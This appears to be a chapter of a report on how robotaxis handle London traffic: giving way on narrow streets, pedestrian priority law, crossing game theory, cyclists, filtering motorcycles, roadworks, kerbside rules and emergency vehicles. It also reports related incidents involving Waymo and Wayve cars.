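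Narrow residential streets probably require more judgement from a robotaxi than any other layout. On a two-way street 7.5 metres wide with cars parked along both kerbs, each row takes up about two metres, which leaves 3.5 metres in the middle. A Mustang Mach-E is about 2.1 metres wide with its mirrors out, so two of them can pass only where a driveway or an empty parking space leaves a gap.

The Highway Code only partly settles who goes first on a London street with cars parked on both sides. Under the code, drivers should give way to oncoming traffic before passing parked cars on their own side, but here that rule applies in both directions. On single-track roads, they should pull into a passing place on their left, or wait opposite one on their right so that the other driver can use it. London drivers do much the same with the gaps between parked cars, and otherwise work out between themselves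 who goes first.

Suppose a robotaxi is going up such a street at 15 mph, and a van 80 metres away is coming down it at the same speed. There is a gap in the parked cars on the robotaxi's left, 20 metres ahead. The van has just passed the last gap it could have pulled into. If neither slows down, they will meet in six seconds, 20 metres beyond the robotaxi's gap, and one of them will have to reverse.

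The robotaxi should pull in, because it can do so without reversing. Gentle braking from 15 mph takes about 11 metres, so the car has to start slowing down within a second and a half to stop at the gap. By then its software must have detected the van, determined that the van has nowhere to go, and checked that the space on the left is long enough and clear of open car doors. The parked cars in front of the gap may have hidden it from further away.

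The van driver can see the robotaxi coming, but may not be able to see the gap, which is on the far side of a line of parked cars. He looks for signs that the robotaxi is giving way, and the clearest is its movement. If it slows early and steers towards the kerb, he will keep coming. If it slows but stays in the middle, he can't tell whether it is giving way or has a problem, and he will probably brake as well.

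Once the robotaxi has pulled in, the van passes and its driver may raise a hand. Before pulling out, the robotaxi has to check behind it, because a cyclist or another car may have followed the van or come up from behind. This takes perhaps ten seconds, and drivers on these streets do it several times a day.

Neither vehicle gets through if both wait. Suppose the van has a gap too, and each vehicle has stopped beside its own. The van driver flashes his headlights, which most London drivers would take to mean "you go". The Highway Code tells drivers to flash their lights only to show that they are there, and never to assume that a flash is an invitation to go. A robotaxi that followed the Code to the letter would stay where it was, but one that treated every flash as an invitation would sometimes drive into the path of a driver who meant "I'm coming through".

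In a simple model of a standoff between two drivers, hesitation lengthens the wait. Suppose that in every two seconds each driver has a probability p of setting off, independently of the other, and that both stop again if they set off together. The standoff ends when exactly one of them moves, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p) in each two-second interval. The wait is shortest when p is one half, averaging four seconds. If both drivers are timid and p is one tenth, it averages about eleven seconds, which is long enough for other cars to pull up behind them and take away the room to reverse.

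Two robotaxis running the same software could do worse. If each follows the same fixed rule and sees the same scene from opposite ends, they may keep waiting, starting and stopping at the same time indefinitely. This could explain why a cab driver saw two self-driving cars stuck face to face until their safety drivers took over, though nobody has published the cause. Engineers can break the symmetry by making each car wait for a random time, or with a rule such as "the car nearer to a gap gives way". Both remedies are simple, but a rule shared by robotaxis doesn't help when one meets a human driver who doesn't know it.

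Supervised rides cannot fully test how people will deal with a robotaxi in this position. A van driver who meets one of Wayve's cars today sees a person at the wheel, and may wave that person through or wait for a nod. When the seat is empty, drivers will have nobody to signal to. Some may hold back out of caution, and others may push forward because they expect the car to give way.

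## What must a car do where pedestrians may cross anywhere?

Pedestrians and drivers also have to work out who goes first, and in London this can happen at almost any point along a road. Chan attributed this to the law, writing that jaywalking (crossing a road away from a pedestrian crossing or against a signal) is illegal in the United States but not in Britain. This is correct for Britain, but American law varies from place to place, and some cities where robotaxis already operate are closer to the British position than Chan's description suggests.

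### Who has priority in Britain

Under the Highway Code's *Introduction*, pedestrians "may use any part of the road" unless signs prohibit them. The Code makes few exceptions. Its *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)* bar people from motorways except in an emergency, from crossing a railway while its red lights show, and from loitering on a crossing. These rules use "MUST NOT", which marks a legal requirement, while many others use "should", which marks advice. Ignoring advice isn't an offence in itself, although a court can consider it when deciding who was liable for a crash. The rule about waiting for the green figure at traffic lights uses "should", so crossing on red isn't in itself an offence.

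Pedestrians may cross anywhere, but away from crossings and junctions they should let traffic pass and wait for a safe gap. At a zebra crossing, which has black and white stripes and flashing beacons but no traffic lights, drivers must give way to anyone on the stripes and should give way to anyone waiting beside them. Giving way becomes a legal duty as soon as someone steps onto the crossing, so a car has to slow down on the approach whenever somebody near the kerb might cross. The Wayve car that accelerated over a zebra during the BBC's ride broke the law only if one of the people beside the crossing had already stepped onto it.

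On 29 January 2022 the government changed *The Highway Code* so that drivers turning into or out of a road should give way to people waiting to cross it as well as to people already crossing. Before that, only people who had started to cross had priority. It is difficult for software to tell who is waiting, because somebody standing on the corner may be about to cross, finishing a phone call or looking for a house number. A robotaxi will hold up the traffic behind it at many of its turns if it stops for all of them, but it will break the rule if it stops only for people who have stepped out.

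### Jaywalking in America

California, where Waymo has operated about 1,000 cars in San Francisco alone, relaxed its jaywalking law on 1 January 2023. Police there may now stop a pedestrian for crossing in the wrong place or against a signal only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. The San Diego Police Department's *"Freedom to Walk Act" Updates to Vehicle Code* (2022), a bulletin for officers, notes that the reform does not legalise jaywalking. As before, the state forbids people to cross outside a crosswalk, the American term for a pedestrian crossing, only between neighbouring junctions that both have traffic signals or police directing traffic. Elsewhere they may cross but must yield to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard.

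New York City Council's *Local Law No. 98* (2024), which took effect in February 2025, allows people to cross any road except a limited-access highway at any point, even against the signal.

Arizona, where Waymo's cars serve Phoenix, has a stricter law for pedestrians. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-793. Crossing at other than crosswalk*, people crossing outside a crosswalk must yield to all vehicles, and between neighbouring junctions with working signals they may cross only in a marked crosswalk. Cities can also ban crossing outside crosswalks in business districts, according to FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 28. Transportation § 28-791*.

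| Place | May people cross away from a crossing? | Who gives way there? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Yes, except on motorways and where signs forbid it | Pedestrians should let traffic pass | No general offence |
| New York City | Yes, except on limited-access highways | Pedestrians | Failing to yield is not a violation |
| California | Yes, except between neighbouring signalled junctions | Pedestrians, if a vehicle is an immediate hazard | Police may step in only if a collision is an immediate danger |
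| Arizona | Yes, except between neighbouring signalled junctions and where a city bans it | Pedestrians | No such limit on police |

California law requires drivers to yield to anyone crossing at a junction, even one without painted lines, whereas Britain only advises turning drivers to do so. Waymo has therefore had years of practice at giving way on corners. But how often people step out depends less on the law than on habit and how crowded the pavements are, and McNamara's complaint about London concerned both.

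### From seeing a person to letting her cross

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 20 mph towards a woman standing at the kerb between two parked cars. The software first has to detect her, perhaps from only her head and shoulders above a bonnet, and track her movement.

The car must judge whether a pedestrian will step out. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews research on this decision. People are more likely to cross in front of an approaching car the longer it will take to arrive. Some studies also found that, for the same arrival time, people were more willing to cross in front of a faster car. They may be judging partly by distance, since a car three seconds away is 27 metres off at 20 mph but 40 metres off at 30 mph. Developers therefore can't assume that pedestrians will take more care around faster traffic.

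Some people start to cross, decide that the gap is too small and go back to the kerb. In heavy traffic, pedestrians tend to cross one lane at a time, so if the woman reaches the white line in the middle of the road, the software has to predict again whether she will wait there.

A car that is unsure whether a pedestrian will cross can slow down. Slowing from 20 to 15 mph for 30 metres adds about one second to the trip and shortens the stopping distance from 12 metres to about eight. That is worth the delay for one such pedestrian. On a shopping street with one every 30 metres, the car would drive at 15 mph the whole way, which may still be right.

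Finally, the car has to show what it intends to do, mostly through its movement. Pedestrians are more likely to believe a car is giving way, and to start crossing, if it stops well short of the crossing. Braking early and stopping a few metres back is therefore clearer than rolling up to the line, but it also encourages people to cross who hadn't planned to.

### Somebody walks out from behind a van

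The Highway Code gives the same stopping distances as TfL, 12 metres at 20 mph and 23 metres at 30 mph. According to RAC's *Stopping distances*, the car travels 6 metres at 20 mph and 9 metres at 30 mph before the driver brakes, which leaves 6 and 14 metres for braking. The Code's figures assume that drivers react in 0.67 seconds, which is probably optimistic. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, by the road safety charity Brake, reports that the Transport Research Laboratory checked this at Brake's request and put the average at 1.5 seconds. At 30 mph the difference adds 11 metres to the stopping distance.

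Suppose a man walks out from behind a parked van when the car is 12 metres away. He walks at 1.4 metres a second, a normal adult pace, and the car is on course to pass one metre from the van's side. He will be in its path 0.7 seconds after he appears and clear of it after about 2.2 seconds. The table shows what happens if the car brakes as hard as the Code assumes. The 0.2-second reaction time for software is an assumption.

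| Speed | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.2 s (software) | 8 m | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| 20 mph | 0.67 s (Highway Code) | 12 m | Just stops |
| 20 mph | 1.5 s (laboratory's average) | 19 m | Hits him at 20 mph |
| 30 mph | 0.2 s (software) | 17 m | Hits him at 17 mph |
| 30 mph | 0.67 s (Highway Code) | 23 m | Hits him at 27 mph |
| 30 mph | 1.5 s (laboratory's average) | 34 m | Hits him at 30 mph |

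Software that reacts that fast has an advantage at both speeds, but the car's speed matters at least as much, since quick software at 30 mph hits the man while an alert human at 20 mph does not.

Under the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should be able to stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear". This severely limits speed beside a parked van. When the front of the car is three metres from the far end of the van, a child could run out from behind it, three metres ahead of the car. To stop in that distance, a driver with the Code's reaction time could travel at no more than about 7 mph, and the imaginary software at no more than about 11 mph.

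Hardly anyone drives along a terraced street at 7 mph. Drivers rely on pedestrians to follow the Highway Code, which advises people crossing between parked vehicles to treat the outer edge of the vehicles as the kerb and stop there to look. Wayve and Waymo have to decide how far their cars should rely on pedestrians doing this. *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, a section of the Code, tells drivers to go slowly near bus stops and ice cream vans because people may emerge suddenly, so the cars can reasonably rely on it less there. Steering a metre further from parked vehicles also helps, since it gives someone walking out between them another 0.7 seconds to notice the car, but many London streets don't have a metre to spare.

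### Crossing as a game of chicken

A car that always stops for pedestrians may struggle to make progress. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed this problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table below shows a simple version, with invented numbers for the seconds lost. The pedestrian's result comes first in each pair. Whoever gives way loses five seconds, and a crash counts as losing a million.

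| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the car keeps going. Stepping out is worth −1,000,000q to the pedestrian on average, and waiting is worth −5. The two are equal when

q = 5 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 200,000

If the chance is higher than that, the pedestrian is better off waiting. It could easily be higher with a human driver, who may be looking at a phone. If the pedestrian knows that the car will always give way, the chance is zero and stepping out is always better. Millard-Ball concluded that people would be able to walk in front of self-driving cars with impunity, and that the resulting delays might put passengers off using them.

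A car travelling at 20 mph cannot stop for someone who steps out five metres ahead, so a sensible pedestrian would exploit a robotaxi's caution only when the car is further away. Many people are also too polite to make a car brake, or unsure whether its sensors have detected them. However, an encounter with one human driver teaches a pedestrian little about the next, whereas cars running the same software behave alike, so anyone who discovers that one always stops can expect the rest of the fleet to stop too.

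In *When should the chicken cross the road?* (2018), Charles Fox, Fanta Camara and colleagues at the University of Leeds modelled a series of decisions instead of a single one. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point, and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. The best strategy for both is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, while always keeping a small chance of not yielding. That small chance acts as a threat that stops the other side from always going first.

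A regulator would probably not accept a robotaxi that sometimes refuses to yield to pedestrians, even if it did so very rarely. If 1,000 cars each met 200 pedestrians a day, a one-in-200,000 chance of refusing to yield would lead to about one refusal a day. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) suggest a milder deterrent, in which a car could come uncomfortably close to people without touching them. Even this could conflict with Britain's Highway Code, under which drivers should not hurry older pedestrians by revving the engine or edging forward.

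Soni and Fox tested the model with a small self-driving vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second and a person on board could cut the power. The volunteers had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But in the best fit, a collision was only as bad as a three-second delay. Anyone would accept a much longer delay to avoid being hit by a real car, so the experiment is weak evidence of how boldly people would behave in front of one.

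The experiment had only three emergency stops in 540 crossings, but they may be more revealing. All the volunteers involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the person with the switch and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Millard-Ball predicted this behaviour from people who know that something will stop the vehicle.

### How a cautious car can freeze

A car can also get stuck when nobody is taking advantage of it. *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, explains how this happens to robots in dense crowds. A typical planner predicted where each person would go as if the robot were not there. The further ahead it predicted, the larger the area in which each person might be. These areas soon merged, so every route appeared to end in a collision and the robot stopped.

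If two people are standing five metres apart and the software allows for each of them to move half a metre per second in either direction, the space certain to be free between them shrinks to two metres after three seconds. That is too narrow for a Mustang Mach-E with its mirrors out. A planner that needed a guaranteed path for longer than that would never set off. Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movement more accurately would not solve this. They proposed predicting the movements of the people and the robot together, because people make room.

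Something similar can happen at an ordinary London side road. A robotaxi that wants to turn left has to give way to everyone crossing or waiting to cross. If people arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and never hold back for the car, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

(e^(λT) − λT − 1) / λ

A car that needs a six-second gap between pedestrians waits about six seconds if one pedestrian arrives every five seconds, and 32 seconds if one arrives every two seconds. At one pedestrian a second, which is plausible beside a busy shopping street, it waits more than six minutes. Human drivers get round the corner much sooner because someone eventually pauses for them, often after the car has crept forward a little. A robotaxi also has to get pedestrians to let it through, without forcing anyone to stop.

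### How people treat real robotaxis

Waymo's cars have become more willing to creep forward. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one move forward at a crossing before a pedestrian had walked all the way across. Waymo said it wanted its cars to be assertive so they would blend in and be more predictable. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the cars now also cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

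Robotaxis sometimes fail to stop for pedestrians. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes how the columnist Geoffrey Fowler repeatedly stepped onto a marked crosswalk and, in a week, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that drove on. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. One man's test cannot give a reliable failure rate, but it undermines the assumption behind Millard-Ball's prediction that a robotaxi always gives way. In London, the same behaviour at a zebra crossing would be illegal.

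Surveys support the prediction more directly. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how people cross in front of self-driving lorries, summarises two of them. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more inclined to make a risky crossing in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and thought it less dangerous. In a Chinese online study that showed videos to 589 people, those who trusted self-driving cars more were more willing to cross. But the respondents faced no traffic, and may have been bolder than they would be at the kerb.

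Some evidence also comes from real streets. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) used Argoverse 2, a public set of recordings from self-driving test cars in American cities. In risky encounters with these cars, pedestrians moved at 1.08 metres a second on average. A model trained on encounters with human-driven cars predicted 2.17 metres a second in the same situations, closer to a jog. People who expect a car to stop have less reason to hurry, so the gap fits Millard-Ball's prediction. But it could also arise because the model had learned from different streets or more dangerous encounters, since no one observed the same pedestrians with both kinds of car.

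The evidence so far gives the prediction modest support. People say they would take more liberties with self-driving cars, and a few volunteers did. But Waymo runs a commercial taxi service in San Francisco, which it could hardly do if most pedestrians there stepped out in front of every one of its cars. A better test would compare how many people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same street. A full answer for London will have to wait until robotaxis there run with no one in the driver's seat.

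### People whom the software may misjudge

Predictions about pedestrians rely on typical behaviour, but some people cross differently. A sighted person who wants to cross usually looks towards the traffic, while a blind person may face straight ahead and stand still until they hear that it is safe to go. Software trained to treat a glance as a sign of wanting to cross might fail to recognise that the blind person is waiting. Even if the car stopped, both might keep waiting, because a stationary electric car is almost silent and the blind person might not know it was there. Stopping well short of the crossing, which reassures sighted people, would make the car even harder to hear.

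The car on Hart's press ride slowed for a blind man before Hart could react, but the man was already edging into the road. Someone standing still at the kerb is a harder test, because the software has no movement from which to infer whether they intend to cross. Deaf people may not hear a car coming, and older people may need longer to cross than the software expects.

Wheelchair and mobility scooter users count as pedestrians under the Highway Code. They sit lower than most adults stand, so a parked car hides more of them. A mobility scooter can travel at up to 8 mph on the road, about two and a half times walking pace. If one came out from behind the van in the earlier example at that speed, it would reach the car's path in less than 0.3 seconds.

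Lewis notes that the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents called for extensive tests of self-driving cars with people of all ethnicities in different daylight, people in robes and skirts, and people in different kinds of wheelchairs and scooters. Others have proposed a shared database that would include how people with guide dogs cross the road. Wayve, Waymo and Baidu do not appear to have published detection rates for any of these groups in London, so the public cannot check how well their cars detect them. An overall detection rate would not be enough, because a system could miss many wheelchair users and still detect nearly all pedestrians.

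By the rule of three, a company would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its car misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 1,000. If each of the 15 cars in London's supervised service passed five wheelchair users a day, the fleet would reach that number in 40 days. If each car met only one person with a guide dog a month, the same test would take nearly 17 years. For the rarest groups, companies would have to stage encounters on a test track or simulate them.

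## How do queues, cyclists, motorcycles and roadworks make driving harder?

A robotaxi in London will spend much of its time in slow traffic. TomTom, a Dutch navigation company, estimates from satnav and phone data that driving ten kilometres in London took an average of about 33 minutes in 2024, a speed of 11 mph. Queues explain only part of this. At a steady 20 mph, with every light green, the trip would still take nearly 19 minutes, so a low speed limit can make a city look slow even when its roads are empty.

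INRIX, an American traffic data company, measures delay by comparing commuters' trips at busy times with the same trips on clear roads, then adding up the difference over a year. It estimated that in 2024 a typical driver lost 101 hours in London and 88 hours in Los Angeles. Over 240 working days, that is about 25 minutes a day in London and 22 in Los Angeles. Longer commutes also lead to more delay, so these figures don't show which city has denser queues. Waymo already runs driverless cars in Los Angeles, so it has experience with long delays.

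London's queues are distinctive mainly for the riders who move through them. TfL estimated that people made about 1.33 million cycle journeys a day in 2024. Many cyclists pass slow cars on either side, as do motorcyclists and food couriers on electric bikes.

### Slower crashes, more negotiation

Slow traffic makes a crash less severe because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed. At 11 mph, a car has about a third of the energy it has at 20 mph and a seventeenth of what it has at 45 mph, a normal speed on a main road in Phoenix. It can also stop within a few metres, and the driver behind has a good chance of stopping too. The benefit is smaller when a motorcycle is involved, because the rider may be going much faster than the queue.

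Slow traffic leaves less room between vehicles. Cars travelling two seconds apart at 20 mph have about 18 metres between them, so a robotaxi joining from a side road may fit in without anybody's help. In a queue, the gaps are perhaps three metres long and a Mustang Mach-E robotaxi is 4.7 metres long, so it can't join until another driver makes room. It has to signal that it is trying to join, usually by edging forward, and then decide whether a driver who has stopped is letting it in or looking at a phone.

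At a yellow box junction, drivers must not enter the painted box until their exit is clear, except when only oncoming traffic is stopping them from turning right. A robotaxi that obeys has to wait until there is a car's length of free road on the far side. In heavy traffic, a driver turning out of a side road may take that space first, and this can happen at every change of the lights. Human drivers who get tired of waiting often enter the box anyway, hoping that the queue ahead is about to move.

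Slow traffic can also increase the number of takeovers per kilometre, even when the software drives equally well. Suppose a car has to settle who goes first once every 20 seconds. It would do so between five and six times per kilometre at 20 mph, but ten times at 11 mph. Software that handled each encounter equally well would therefore need nearly twice as many takeovers per kilometre in the slower traffic. A company comparing London with Phoenix should count takeovers per hour as well as per kilometre.

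### Cyclists on both sides

The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. If the cyclist's outer handlebar is one metre from the kerb, the far side of an overtaking Mach-E has to be about 4.6 metres from the kerb. Most London lanes are little more than three metres wide, so the car must cross well into the oncoming lane.

A robotaxi overtaking a cyclist may also have to stay in the oncoming lane for several seconds. At 20 mph, it gains only about 3.6 metres a second on a cyclist travelling at 12 mph. It has to gain roughly 20 metres to get from a safe distance behind the cyclist to a safe distance in front, which takes five or six seconds and about 50 metres of road. An oncoming car at 20 mph would cover another 50 metres in that time, so the robotaxi needs about 100 metres of clear road.

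Overtaking a cyclist in London often achieves little because, at the city's average speed, the cyclist will catch up at the next red light and the car will have to pass again. Hart complained that Wayve's car followed a cyclist it could have overtaken, but staying behind is sometimes the better decision, and a passenger who cannot see far ahead is badly placed to judge.

Queues make left turns more dangerous because cyclists may come up between a waiting robotaxi and the kerb. Under the Highway Code, drivers should not cut across a cyclist who is going straight on. A human driver has to check a mirror, look over a shoulder and then look ahead again before moving. A robotaxi's sensors cover all these directions at once, which should be an advantage, but its software still has to predict whether a cyclist ten metres back will slow down for the turning car or try to get past.

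### Turning right out of a queue

Motorcyclists also pass between lanes of slow traffic, or between a queue and the middle of the road. This is called filtering and is legal in Britain, though under the Highway Code riders should keep their speed low. Most American states forbid it, but California allows it, so Waymo's cars have encountered filtering motorcycles in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Arizona allows it only at low speed past stopped vehicles.

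Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn right into a side street. The oncoming side has a queue in the nearer lane and a bus lane beside the kerb. Motorcycles are allowed to use most bus lanes on TfL's roads. A van driver in the queue stops short of the side street and waves the robotaxi through.

When a van driver waves a robotaxi through a turn, the wave means only that the van will wait. The driver may not have checked for a motorcycle coming up the bus lane, and the van blocks the robotaxi's view of that lane. If the robotaxi accelerates gently from a standstill, it takes almost four seconds to fully clear both lanes. A motorcycle at 20 mph travels 34 metres in that time, so the turn is safe only if the bus lane is empty for at least that distance.

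The car therefore has to creep forward until it can see past the van. A human driver's eyes are about two metres behind the front bumper, so when they are still one metre short of the van's far side, the front of the car is already a metre into the bus lane. If the corner of the van is two metres to the driver's left, a motorcycle coming down the middle of the bus lane comes into view only about five metres away. At 20 mph, it will arrive in just over half a second.

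Sensors at the front of the car reduce this problem because they reach the edge of the van before the car has entered the bus lane. Waymo's Jaguars have lidar low on the body as well as on the roof. Software can also treat the space behind the van as if it hid a motorcycle until the sensors show that the lane is clear. If the car creeps forward at 2 mph, it can stop within about 30 centimetres. However, this makes the turn slower, and the van driver may lose patience and close the gap.

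Another motorcycle may be filtering up behind the robotaxi, along the right-hand side of the robotaxi's own queue. The robotaxi also crosses that rider's path when it starts to turn. The software has to check behind immediately before the car moves, even if the car has been indicating for a minute, because other vehicles may have hidden the indicator from a rider 30 metres back.

### The collision on the Old Kent Road

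Late on Saturday 27 June 2026, a Waymo car and a motorcycle collided on the Old Kent Road in south London. According to O'Malley (2026), in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, the car was leaving a queue to turn right into Marcia Street, and the motorcycle was coming the other way. A photograph spread online, and many people took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous.

Waymo told O'Malley that one of its specialists was driving the car manually and that the collision was at low speed. It said the motorcyclist could stand and walk immediately afterwards and declined to go in an ambulance. O'Malley understands that the software had driven the car along the Old Kent Road, and that the specialist took full control while it was stopped in traffic, then pulled out and hit the motorcyclist. Waymo's quoted statement does not cover that sequence, though the company said it was cooperating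 with the local authorities. No police finding appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the motorcycle was filtering.

If a human was driving, the collision is no evidence of how well Waymo's software turns right out of a queue. O'Malley, who supports self-driving cars, took it as another example of the danger of human drivers, but a single low-speed crash is weak evidence of that. It would be useful to know whether the specialist took over because the software was hesitating over the turn or for a reason unrelated to its driving.

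Taking over from the software can itself be dangerous. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a collision in Mountain View, California. A car on the left moved suddenly towards the Waymo vehicle's lane, so the test driver took control and steered quickly into the right-hand lane. The driver had not seen a motorcyclist who had just moved out from behind to pass on that side, and the vehicle's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider. Someone who has been watching the software drive has a second or two to decide what to do and check all round the car. There is more to check in a London queue because motorcycles can pass on either side.

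### Roadworks

Utility companies and highway authorities dig up London's streets hundreds of thousands of times a year. Each set of works can change the road layout overnight. A trench may replace a lane, with cones directing traffic onto the other side of the road while the old white lines still lead into the trench.

At roadworks, the software has to recognise that the cones override the painted lane markings and, if it also uses a stored map, that the map is out of date. Misjudging either could leave the car stuck at the barrier or send it into the wrong lane. The car must also be able to drive on what is normally the wrong side of the road, but only where the works require it.

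Roadworks also bring temporary traffic lights, which stand on the pavement or in the road, often at an angle, where there was no permanent signal before. A light may be broken, or a lorry may have knocked it so that it faces the wrong way. Where the works leave only one lane, the lights let traffic through from each end in turn, and a slow cyclist may still be coming towards the robotaxi when its light turns green. The robotaxi has to check that the lane is empty before it enters, because there may be no room to pass.

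At some roadworks, a worker directs traffic with a stop/go board, which drivers must obey and software can learn to recognise like any other sign. Hand gestures are much harder to interpret, because a raised palm might mean "stop" or "thank you", and a wave could be for the robotaxi, the lorry behind it or a colleague on a digger. The software has to decide who the gesture is for, what it means and whether the person making it can tell that the road is clear.

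Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* describes a 20-minute demonstration of Wayve's software in Detroit in September 2025. The car, a prototype Mach-E with six cameras and a radar, followed a route Wayve had planned in advance. It made its own decisions until it stopped at a junction in a part of the city centre full of construction. A worker across the street gestured at the car, trying to coordinate how it should proceed. The safety driver gestured back, took the controls and drove on.

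This does not show whether the software would have failed. The car had stopped safely and might have set off correctly a few seconds later. Carlos may have found it rude to ignore someone who was waving at him. But the worker got a response only because there was a person in the car. With nobody in the driver's seat, a car that cannot interpret the gesture has to wait, find another way round or get help from someone watching remotely, and meanwhile the worker does not know whether the car has detected the gesture.

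When a cyclist was preparing to cross the street where the car was about to turn right, the same software handled it without help, waiting for the cyclist before turning. Rudi Rankin, Wayve's marketing director, told Tech Brew that such encounters are very hard to program as rules because there is no simple choice between going and stopping. He said Wayve's model learns to handle them from millions of examples. Learning from examples probably works better for cyclists than for gesturing workers, since any fleet driving through a city records far more cyclists.

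On the New York Times ride a year later, Wayve's car drove itself through construction zones in central London, according to The Irish Times. Its cars also got past roadworks on earlier press rides. These rides are encouraging, but no reporter mentioned a worker directing the car with hand signals, so they don't show that Wayve has solved the problem it had in Detroit.

### Stopping at the kerb

A robotaxi also has to stop for its passengers, which may be harder in London than driving between stops. On red routes, which are main roads that TfL marks with red lines, a double red line bans stopping at any time, even to let somebody out. A single red line bans stopping during the hours on the signs, and marked bays allow short stops. TfL exempts black cabs picking up or dropping off passengers, and any vehicle picking up or dropping off a disabled person with a Blue Badge. Uber's Wayve cars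 work as private hire vehicles, so on much of a red route they cannot stop outside a passenger's door as a black cab can.

The Irish Times describes London's bus lanes as emerging and disappearing along the road, and their hours vary. Private hire vehicles may not drive along a TfL bus lane during its operating hours, but they can generally pull into one to pick up or drop off a passenger if the kerb markings allow stopping. Cars must stay out of a cycle lane with a solid white edge during its hours, and nobody may park on the zigzag lines beside a pedestrian crossing. A robotaxi's software therefore needs the rules for each stretch of kerb at each time of day.

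When a robotaxi reaches the legal pick-up spot it has chosen, a delivery van may be occupying it, or the passenger may not be ready. A human driver can phone the passenger, wait partly in a gateway, or stop briefly where stopping is banned and risk being caught on camera. A robotaxi that follows the rules may have to go round the block, which can take ten minutes in London.

A robotaxi that stops in the traffic lane delays the vehicles behind it. If 600 vehicles an hour use the lane, one arrives every six seconds, so a passenger who takes a minute to load a suitcase holds up ten of them, one of which might be a bus with 60 people on board. The stopping place that would delay others least may be 100 metres further on, but that is too far for some people who have difficulty walking.

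A passenger getting out may open the door into the path of a cyclist. A cab driver can look in the mirror and tell the passenger to wait, but a driverless car would have to detect the cyclist coming up behind and give a warning, or keep the door shut until the bike has passed.

### Making way for an ambulance

The Highway Code advises drivers who hear a siren to consider where the emergency vehicle is going and let it pass, while still obeying traffic signs. They should pull over if necessary, but avoid braking sharply near a junction or stopping on a narrow stretch. So a robotaxi cannot just stop where it is, although that would be its safest response to many other problems.

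When traffic is queuing on a narrow street, every car has to make room for a fire engine to get through. If a street is seven metres wide and has a line of Mach-Es in each direction, pulling them all right up to the kerb leaves 2.8 metres between the lines, just enough for a fire engine about 2.5 metres wide. If one car stays in the middle of its lane, the gap beside it shrinks to 2.1 metres and the fire engine is stuck. A robotaxi has to recognise the siren early, work out its direction despite echoes off the buildings, and move over before the car in front blocks it in. If it is first in the queue at a red light, it also has to make room without driving through the light.

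American emergency crews have had trouble with robotaxis. Lewis cites a 2023 Forbes count of at least 74 "disruptive episodes" between San Francisco's fire department and cars run by Waymo and its former rival Cruise. In January of that year, a driverless car kept moving towards the scene of a fire until a firefighter broke one of its windows. Another time, a Waymo car turned into the path of an emergency vehicle and stayed there despite the lights and siren. Those reports are more than three years old, and the software has changed since, but they show that a car that is cautious in ordinary traffic can still get in the way when the safe thing to do is move.

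*Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Jaffer, 2026) mentions that a Waymo vehicle veered into an active crime scene in Harlesden, in north-west London, which worried people in the borough of Brent. It is unclear whether the software was driving. If a person was, the incident would not be evidence about the software, and neither is the collision on the Old Kent Road.

Lewis points out that neither TfL's January 2025 policy on self-driving vehicles nor its guidance for trials covered access for emergency vehicles. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services", and wants the guidance TfL is now writing to require clear plans for them. Waymo plans to strengthen its relationships with Britain's emergency services as it expands its team there. Crews need to know how to stop a driverless car, move it and reach someone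 who can instruct it. Agreeing on these procedures in advance would help at a cordon, but in moving traffic the car still has to get out of the way by itself.

### Would robotaxis lengthen the queues?

Assembly members have argued over whether robotaxis would add to the traffic that makes London hard to drive in. The Mayor wants to cut traffic by up to 15% and have 80% of trips made on foot, by bike or by public transport by 2041. Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy at TfL, told the committee on 9 June 2026 that, at best, robotaxis would be another private hire fleet, but one whose size would not be limited by a shortage of drivers. Jaffer reports that Ableman feared operators would concentrate on the busiest places, delay buses and so push more people into cars. He preferred Oslo's trials, which use self-driving vehicles to take people to stations from areas with poor public transport.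 At a second hearing, on 24 June, Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign also warned of more congestion. According to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, Waymo and Freenow replied that they try to minimise the distance their cars drive without passengers. They also said that their services could meet demand that existing transport does not.

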